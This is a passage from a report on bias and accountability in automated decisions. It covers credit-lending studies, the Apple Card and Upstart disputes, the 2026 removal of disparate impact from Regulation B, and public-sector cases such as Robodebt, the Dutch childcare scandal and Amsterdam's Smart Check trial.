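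The strongest recent study of approvals is *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), by Bhutta, Hizmo and Daniel Ringo. Unlike earlier researchers, they could see what government-backed underwriting software, which did not use race, had recommended for each application. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts, and the software recommended them for approval less often. After the researchers accounted for these risk factors, the gap in refusals shrank to one or two percentage points, and risks missing from their data explained at least some of the rest.

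This is good evidence that lenders now rarely refuse a minority applicant whom they would have approved if she were white. It is much weaker evidence about disparate impact, because the researchers took the risk factors as given. If a credit score understates the reliability of people who have always paid rent on time, adjusting for the score hides the resulting disparity. The study also covers conventional underwriting software, not the general-purpose language models that generated higher rate recommendations for Black applicants in experiments.

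### Who gains from a more accurate model

A better prediction model helps some applicants and hurts others, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose an old model estimates a 10% chance of default for each of 100 white and 100 Black applicants. A new model uses a pattern that the old one missed, which lowers the estimate to 5% for 120 applicants and raises it to 17.5% for the other 80. The overall average is still 10%. But if 70 of the 120 applicants with lower estimates are white and 50 are Black, the average estimate falls to 8.75% for white applicants and rises to 11.25% for Black applicants.

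In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in the records of more than nine million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default with logistic regression, which is the traditional method, and with machine-learning models that can pick up more complicated patterns. They then put both sets of predictions into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market to estimate who would get a loan and at what interest rate.

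The machine-learning models predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit. According to a summary by FinRegLab, a research organisation, Fuster and colleagues' market simulations found that approvals would probably rise in every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Whether this is good for those groups depends on how one weighs the benefit to new borrowers against the higher prices some existing borrowers would pay.

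The new model might have widened the gap by inferring each borrower's race from other facts, or by fitting the relationship between those facts and default more closely. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the closer fit, so a lender that removed proxies for race from its model would leave most of the effect in place. The study's data cover only people who got a mortgage, a limitation similar to the car-loan bank's.

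### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said that Apple's staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, reported a similar gap in his household.

New York State's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) draws on interviews, internal records and underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. For the people who had complained, the bank could cite lawful reasons for its decisions, such as credit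 scores, debts and missed payments.

The regulator criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but lenders assess each person's own credit history. Someone who has spent years using a card on her husband's account may have little history of her own. The bank could have explained this in a clear letter at the start.

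The investigators answered the question that the complaints raised, using better data than any outsider could have obtained. But comparing men and women with similar credit records cannot show whether the bank could have judged creditworthiness in a way that disadvantaged fewer women. An investigator has to build other models to find that out.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Since many models can be about equally accurate, a lender may be able to find one with a smaller disparity. The commentary on Regulation B made this legally important until July 2026. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) summarises the old test of whether the lender could reasonably meet its business need "as well" by less disparate means.

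A lender can search for such an alternative in six steps:

1. It chooses how to measure performance, such as the number of defaults among approved loans when each model approves the same share of applicants.
2. It builds many models by changing the features, the settings or the random starting point of the training. It can also instruct the training program to penalise disparities.
3. It tests every model on past applicants who were not in the training data, and records both performance and impact ratio.
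4. It discards any model that does worse on both measures than another.
5. It decides how much performance it will give up for a smaller disparity.
6. It tests the chosen model again on fresh data, because the best of several hundred models will owe some of its success to luck.

Suppose the search produces the four alternatives below. As before, the lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default.

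| Model | Defaults per 1,000 loans | Profit per 1,000 loans | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 | $700,000 | 0.72 |
| A | 50 | $700,000 | 0.76 |
| B | 51 | $694,000 | 0.82 |
| C | 58 | $652,000 | 0.90 |
| D | 52 | $688,000 | 0.75 |

Model D is worse than model A on both measures, so the lender discards it. Model A would not reduce profit, and a lender that knew about it would struggle to defend keeping the current model. Model B would reduce profit by less than 1% and satisfy the four-fifths rule. Model C would reduce profit by about 7%. The search cannot show whether B or C performs "as well" as the current model, because the law does not specify how close the performance must be. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) observed in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that regulators had not told lenders how to use the techniques fairness researchers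 had developed.

The online lender Upstart and its monitor could not agree on this point. Upstart's model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay about $3,500 more on a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's method but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model as an independent monitor.

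The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants, and it identified alternative models with a smaller gap. It proposed treating an alternative as comparable if its performance fell within the statistical uncertainty around the current model's performance. Upstart thought this standard gave too little weight to the loss of accuracy. In its final report, in March 2024, the monitor said the two sides had reached an impasse.

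The monitor's approach has a sensible basis, because a lender that cannot show its current model is better has a weak reason for keeping the larger disparity. If the lender in the table had tested each model on 10,000 approved loans, chance could shift a model's result by about four defaults per 1,000 in either direction. Model B's one extra default is well within that range, while model C's eight are outside it.

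A lender can answer, however, that one extra default per 1,000 loans costs $6 million over a million loans if the difference is real. Testing both models on the same applicants also gives a more precise comparison than the range around a single model suggests. Under a standard that depends on statistical uncertainty, a lender with little test data would have to give up more accuracy than one with plenty. The extra defaults also harm borrowers as well as shareholders.

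Lenders also worry that choosing a model for its effect on Black applicants is a decision based on race. Supporters of searching for such models reply that the chosen model applies the same rules to everyone and does not use an applicant's race as an input. That reply is more convincing for model A than for a model that the lender trained with a penalty for racial disparities. An auditor should check how an alternative model raised the impact ratio, because a lender could raise the ratio by refusing more white applicants without approving any more applicants from other groups.

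In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue that a purely numerical definition is inadequate and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness, because a model that looks accurate and fair on past data may be neither on new applicants. They also proved that there are mathematical and computational limits on finding the best alternative, but found these limits weak enough that a lender can often search usefully. Their results weaken the case of a lender that refuses to search on the grounds that the task is impossible, and of a claimant who finds a better model only in hindsight.

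### Giving reasons for a refusal

With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by seeing where the applicant lost points. A more complicated model may penalise combinations of facts. Suppose a woman who was refused a car loan has large debts and has lived at her address for only a short time. The model gives applicants with both of these an 18% chance of default, and everyone else a 12% chance.

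If the calculation starts with someone who has neither the debts nor the short residence, adding the debts changes nothing, and adding the short residence then raises the risk by six points, so length of residence seems to be the reason. In the opposite order, the debts seem to be the reason. A common technique, the Shapley value, averages over every order and assigns three points to each. A letter that named only length of residence would be defensible under one calculation but would still mislead the applicant, because paying off her debts would have brought her below the bank's 14% limit for automatic approval.

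The Court of Justice of the European Union has gone further than US law on what applicants may learn. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a decision that significantly affects someone may rest solely on automated processing only in certain cases, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The person then usually has a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

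The SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, concerned a gap in that protection. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculated her score. The agency told her the score and some general principles but kept its method secret. It argued that the restrictions did not apply to it because the lender had made the decision. But the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how the score worked. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules by leaving a formal final step to its client. National courts must still decide how strongly a particular lender relied on a score.

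In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that stating the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could be.

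Under that approach, the woman in the example could learn that she would have got the loan if her debts had been smaller, whereas a US lender may name only the factor. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Customers have to ask for the explanation, and the ruling gives them no right to a better decision, but an explanation gives them something specific to challenge.

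### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

US lenders still have to give reasons for a refusal, but federal credit rules no longer require them to justify disparities between groups. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing it, which took effect on July 21. By then the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

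Most of the CFPB's argument concerns the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In earlier cases, the Supreme Court looked for language about the consequences of an action. For example, the employment laws forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable. The credit law forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits. The bureau concluded that this phrase concerns the lender's reasons, not the effects of its policy.

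The bureau also objected on policy grounds. It was concerned that lenders who fear liability will consider race to even out their results, which may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, or will avoid new policies that would expand credit. It added that liability could burden developers and users of AI models.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The report cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in employment. Critics also noted that the law sets punitive damages partly by how far a violation "was intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The bureau replied that the law's text outweighs a committee's report and that intention can come in degrees. Two federal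 appeals courts had accepted disparate impact under the law, and two others had assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

The new text still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected trait if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The intent requirement is a large change for automated lending, because an investigator now has to show what the people behind a model intended. Under the old rule, a claimant could start from the model's results and then ask for a less discriminatory alternative. The final rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

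Two lawsuits seek to overturn the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule on Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two fair-lending consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. NFHA (2026) argues in the complaint that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. The plaintiffs also claim that the bureau's acting director was not validly in office, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The consultancies have a commercial interest in the outcome because lenders pay them to test for disparities.

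The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so the rule remains in force. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the groups representing them.

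### What state law still reaches

Lenders cannot safely stop testing for disparities in the meantime because, according to Mondaq, they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Several lenders' groups had asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race for these tests, but it declined to add anything to the rule.

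In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. According to the attorney general, Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The company had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for disparate impact. Under the settlement, Earnest also agreed to test its models and set up a system to govern them.

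The college default rate resembles the education data in the Upstart dispute. The outcomes differed because the attorney general could threaten to sue, while Upstart's monitor could only make recommendations. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The attorney general also relied partly on the federal credit law, so a state that brings a similar case now may have to rely more on its own statutes.

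In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the court agrees, lenders could use the same argument against similar rules in other states.

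## Inquiries, judgments and trials in public administration

Investigators can often learn more about a government's automated decisions than about a private company's. A royal commission can question ministers under oath and read the legal advice they received, and journalists can use public records laws to obtain a model's code. Some of the best-documented failures of automated decision-making therefore concern public benefits.

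### Robodebt's arithmetic

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known publicly as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had declared.

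Take a woman who earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she has no income. She declares everything correctly. Her income for the year is $26,000, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. (These benefit rules are invented.)

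- Her true entitlement: $500 × 13 = $6,500
- Her entitlement according to the software: ($500 − 0.5 × $800) × 13 = $1,300
- The false debt: $6,500 − $1,300 = $5,200

The government could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $5,720, although she owes nothing.

Income averaging is reliable for people with steady pay, which many people on benefits do not have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense*, which summarises an expert report to the official inquiry, gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

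Robodebt did not use advanced AI, so a law that covered only machine learning would not have applied to it. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, quotes Anton van den Hengel, the director of an AI research centre in Adelaide, who attributes the failure to ordinary human decisions applied at scale. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, add that because the algorithm was so simple, its harms were entirely predictable.

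### How the burden of proof moved

The government set up a Royal Commission, its most powerful form of public inquiry, which reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what happened.

The benefits department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

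The department now treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. Disproving it could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

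In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see what they had to disprove.

### Warnings that officials set aside

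The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and several people told the government that averaging did not comply with it.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Officials told ministers that the law would have to change, but the later cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said no change was needed |
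| 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was lawful | Officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied |
| Various dates | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
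| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second law officer, said that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence | The government settled a court case and announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone |

The Ombudsman's investigation was in effect an audit against a legal norm, and it made matters worse. He depended on the department for evidence and decided that his report would not question the legality of averaging. He concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

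Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people who received debt notices could not learn that others had successfully challenged the same calculation. The department could also have appealed against rulings it disagreed with, but that might have produced a ruling that applied to everyone.

### Compensation and responsibility

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By then the government had agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). An earlier settlement had not accounted for what the Royal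 Commission later uncovered. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. It also reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide.

AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned to make the new payments before the end of 2026 and exempt them from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the necessary bill in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

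The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct: one intentionally misled another department in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either person for prosecution, because key admissions they had made were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

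The two inquiries differed in emphasis. According to Murray and colleagues, the Royal Commission criticised ministers for failing to ask properly whether the scheme was legal. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for the failure of Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015, to realise that he had received misleading advice. These conclusions are compatible, since a minister can ask too few questions without being corrupt.

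### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials used a predictive model, but much of the harm came from what they did after it had flagged someone.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a model that scored claims for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed each high-scoring claim without knowing why the model had selected it. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials refused to tell parents what evidence was missing from their claims.

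The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the amount parents had to repay depended on how officials read the law. For years, the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not document a €500 payment might owe all €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

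An unbiased model would have spread these bills more evenly between Dutch and non-Dutch parents without making them smaller. A more lenient repayment rule would have prevented the worst debts, though officials would still have investigated non-Dutch parents more often. An audit of the model alone could therefore have found the discrimination but missed the repayment rule that ruined families.

The scandal affected tens of thousands of people, as the journalist Melissa Heikkilä reported, and brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using information about dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the tax authority should have deleted this information in 2014 but still held it for 1.4 million people in 2018.

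### The SyRI judgment

A court can stop a system without knowing its error rate. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. Galdón-Clavell notes that in 2020 the District Court of The Hague found it unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

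The court held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it scored nor the judges could check how it worked. The judgment shows that a court can treat secrecy as a reason to rule against a public agency, whereas vendors of hiring software have mostly used secrecy to keep auditors out. Because the judges could not check the model, the judgment is not evidence that SyRI discriminated or made many mistakes.

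### Taking apart Rotterdam's model

Journalists managed to examine a similar system in Rotterdam, which pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people a year. In 2017 the city began scoring recipients for fraud risk with a model from the consulting firm Accenture. The model was trained on past fraud investigations and used details such as age, gender and Dutch language ability, according to a WIRED story republished by 1619 Education.

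Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that worked with WIRED, approached dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam was willing to share its code (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The city also supplied the list of variables, its evaluations of the model's performance and its data scientists' handbook. The reporters still could not calculate anyone's score, because training code does not contain what a model has learned. Rotterdam gave them the trained model after it faced possible court action under public records law.

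With the trained model, the reporters could calculate scores themselves and study how a person's characteristics affected the score. This resembles a paired test, except that the reporters could also look inside the model. Like other paired tests, it could not show whether people with high scores had committed fraud.

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias either.

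### What Amsterdam did to make Smart Check fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the project. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its own staff. A mistaken investigation can be distressing, because investigators may demand bank statements, call people to meetings and visit their homes.

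The city took more precautions than most public agencies:

- It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects a score. Smart Check used 15 facts, on matters such as housing, income and savings, and none of them directly stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background.
- It assessed the likely effects on privacy and human rights before the trial, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the national government's online entry for the system.
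- It had one employee check each flag, a second investigate and a third make the final decision. It also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.
- It chose a measure of fairness and explained why.
- It tested the model on real applications before using it to decide whom to investigate.

The choice of measure mattered because the first version of Smart Check gave conflicting results:

| Result for the first version | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
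|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Because these base rates differ so much, an imperfect model could not have produced equal figures for both groups in every row. The base rates were also doubtful, because they came from past investigations and the city admitted that its staff's labels were subjective.

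The city chose the second measure, the chance that a member of a group will face a mistaken investigation, reasoning that the groups should share this burden equally. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

### The test, the correction and the live trial

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The staff's own decisions showed different biases. Staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

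To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, the records might contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom merited investigation, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom did. If each of the 60 non-Western cases that merited investigation counts as five sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, the totals become 50 and 50. For Western applicants, the 40 cases that merited investigation count as one and a quarter each and the other 60 as five sixths, which also gives 50 and 50. The training data then give the model less basis for treating facts associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of a problem.

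On the past applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same chance of being wrongly flagged, and overall the model looked fairer than the staff. But it also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table and increased an existing disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not tried to correct.

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model to screen all new applications for about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city also investigated more people than before, and these investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than those staff had started. In November 2023 the city announced it was abandoning the project.

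Lighthouse Reports offers a partial explanation for the poor performance. More than half the cases in the training data merited investigation, but in ordinary work staff had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 60% of the cases that merit investigation and wrongly flags 26% of the rest:

- If 500 of 1,000 applications merit investigation, it flags 300 correctly and 130 wrongly.
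- If only 70 of 1,000 do, it flags 42 correctly and 242 wrongly.

The city could have wrongly flagged fewer applications by raising the score at which the model flagged them. That would not necessarily have removed the reversed bias, nor would it have explained it. The cause of the reversal remains unknown, but the applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the correction may have fitted the earlier data too closely.

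The trial was also harder to interpret because the model completely replaced screening by staff, so nobody knows how staff would have treated the same applicants. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to staff and half to the model, it could have compared the two directly.

The reporters also had to trust some of the city's data without checking it, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city ran their tests itself and sent them the totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

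### What defenders and critics conclude

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) contrasts the views of two people who followed the Smart Check project. De Koning saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while De Zwart thought it put welfare recipients' rights at risk in a way that no technical adjustment could fix.

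The trial gives each of them some support. The city measured its own system, found that it did not work and stopped within months, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after its effects had become public. Abandoning the model did not make the city's decisions unbiased, because screening returned to staff whose decisions were also unequal. But some applicants faced mistaken investigations during the trial, and the city had not predicted the result despite all its preparation. The trial is good evidence that passing a fairness test on past data is not enough, though one model in one city cannot show that a fair version is impossible.

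De Zwart's objection does not depend on the error rates. If it is wrong to score people for suspicion because they have asked for help, it is still wrong when the scores are more accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a study of benefit recipients, suggests that many of them would agree. It reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems.

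### Austria's scores for jobseekers

Governments also use scores to decide whom to help. Austria's public employment service developed a model that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. The service planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group, reasoning that people with good prospects did not need it and people with poor prospects would benefit too little.

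Galdón-Clavell, citing a 2020 study by Allhutter and colleagues, notes that the model's inputs included gender and care obligations. Being a woman lowered a person's score, and critics objected that the service was using employers' discrimination as a reason to treat women differently. A defender could reply that a model that ignored this discrimination would overestimate women's prospects. Whether a lower score hurt a woman also depended on her starting group, since it could move her from the top group to the middle one, where she would get more help, or from the middle group to the bottom.

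Achterhold and colleagues tested the model in 2025 on records of young jobseekers in Vienna. They found that it would put more than 30% of the jobseekers in the wrong group, which they considered too inaccurate for practical use. It also tended to place women in the top group by mistake, so they would have missed out on support. Critics looking only at the model's formula could easily have expected the opposite. The results come from young people in one city and may not hold for older jobseekers, whom the model treated differently.

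### How common these failures are

Inquiries and court cases are good at finding causes and assigning responsibility. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, and without that evidence the public might never have learned that officials had misled the Ombudsman. But people set up inquiries because something has gone wrong, so their findings cannot show what share of government systems fail. Journalists have a similar problem, since they can examine only systems whose records they can obtain.

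According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, which reviews many systems, said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms.

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority questioned the legality of more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms, about half of those it had reviewed. The tax authority replied that the regulator had only raised doubts and had not ruled the algorithms illegal (Bits of Freedom, *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*, 2025). Even if the doubts were justified, they would show how often one agency failed to meet its legal duties, but not how many people it harmed.

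To estimate a failure rate, an investigator would need a complete list of systems, which few governments have, and a way to test a random sample of them.

### Impact assessments

Canada requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated decision system. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects, and their answers place the system at one of four levels of impact. A higher level brings stricter duties, such as outside review and a final decision by a person. The department must publish the result.

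This process makes officials consider possible harms while they can still change the design, and it gives outsiders something to criticise. Its main weakness is that the department assesses itself. The officials who proposed Robodebt told the cabinet that they needed no change in the law, and they could have given the same false answer on a questionnaire. Officials can also give honest answers that are wrong, as Amsterdam's experience suggests.

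The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. The framework would give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

Three years later, the government was still working on a framework, which it had asked the attorney-general to develop, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Until the framework exists, the rules are scattered. In *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances in which an Australian statute authorises automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without.

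In November 2025, Australia made an automated tool compulsory for setting the level of aged care support people receive. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when a person's health had worsened and the tool assigned less support. By mid-2026, people had asked the health department to review 834 of these decisions.

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require that humans oversee high-risk decisions and have the power to override them. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that a late fix for the care tool applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

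The legal scholar Terry Carney wrote an article that helped prompt the 2018 legal advice that officials shelved. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the procedural reforms give individuals more protection but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. A government that expects large savings from people on benefits still has a reason to build another.

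### Registers and inventories

Public registers are meant to tell people which systems their government uses. The Dutch register has an entry for Smart Check that lists its data, safeguards and impact assessments, which is far more than most private companies disclose. The entry correctly marks the system as out of use, but it still contains the claims that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at identifying applications to investigate. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the project, and it still does not mention that the trial contradicted these claims.

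Anyone relying on the register would therefore conclude that Smart Check had succeeded. A register would be more useful if agencies had to publish their trial results and correct earlier claims, and if someone outside the agency checked the entries.

Australia's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews. None of the 23 had published a policy on how it used automated decision-making.

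New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own systems. In 2023 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, criticised the city's approach to governing AI as incomplete and ad hoc. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes the comptroller's August 2026 follow-up. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But it still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

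The city replied that its latest annual report, published in March, had listed a record number of tools. A longer list is some progress, but without an independent count nobody can tell how many tools are missing. An agency also has little incentive to report a tool that might embarrass it.

A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability could address part of this problem. City law requires the office to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. The city was supposed to create it by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further about the office's work.

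## New York City's compulsory bias audits and what follows a bad result

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must hire an outside auditor, although the city lets its own agencies report which software they use. The law shows what companies do when they have to commission an audit and publish the result, whereas a voluntary audit, such as the one at pymetrics, shows what a cooperative company will allow.

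### What the law requires

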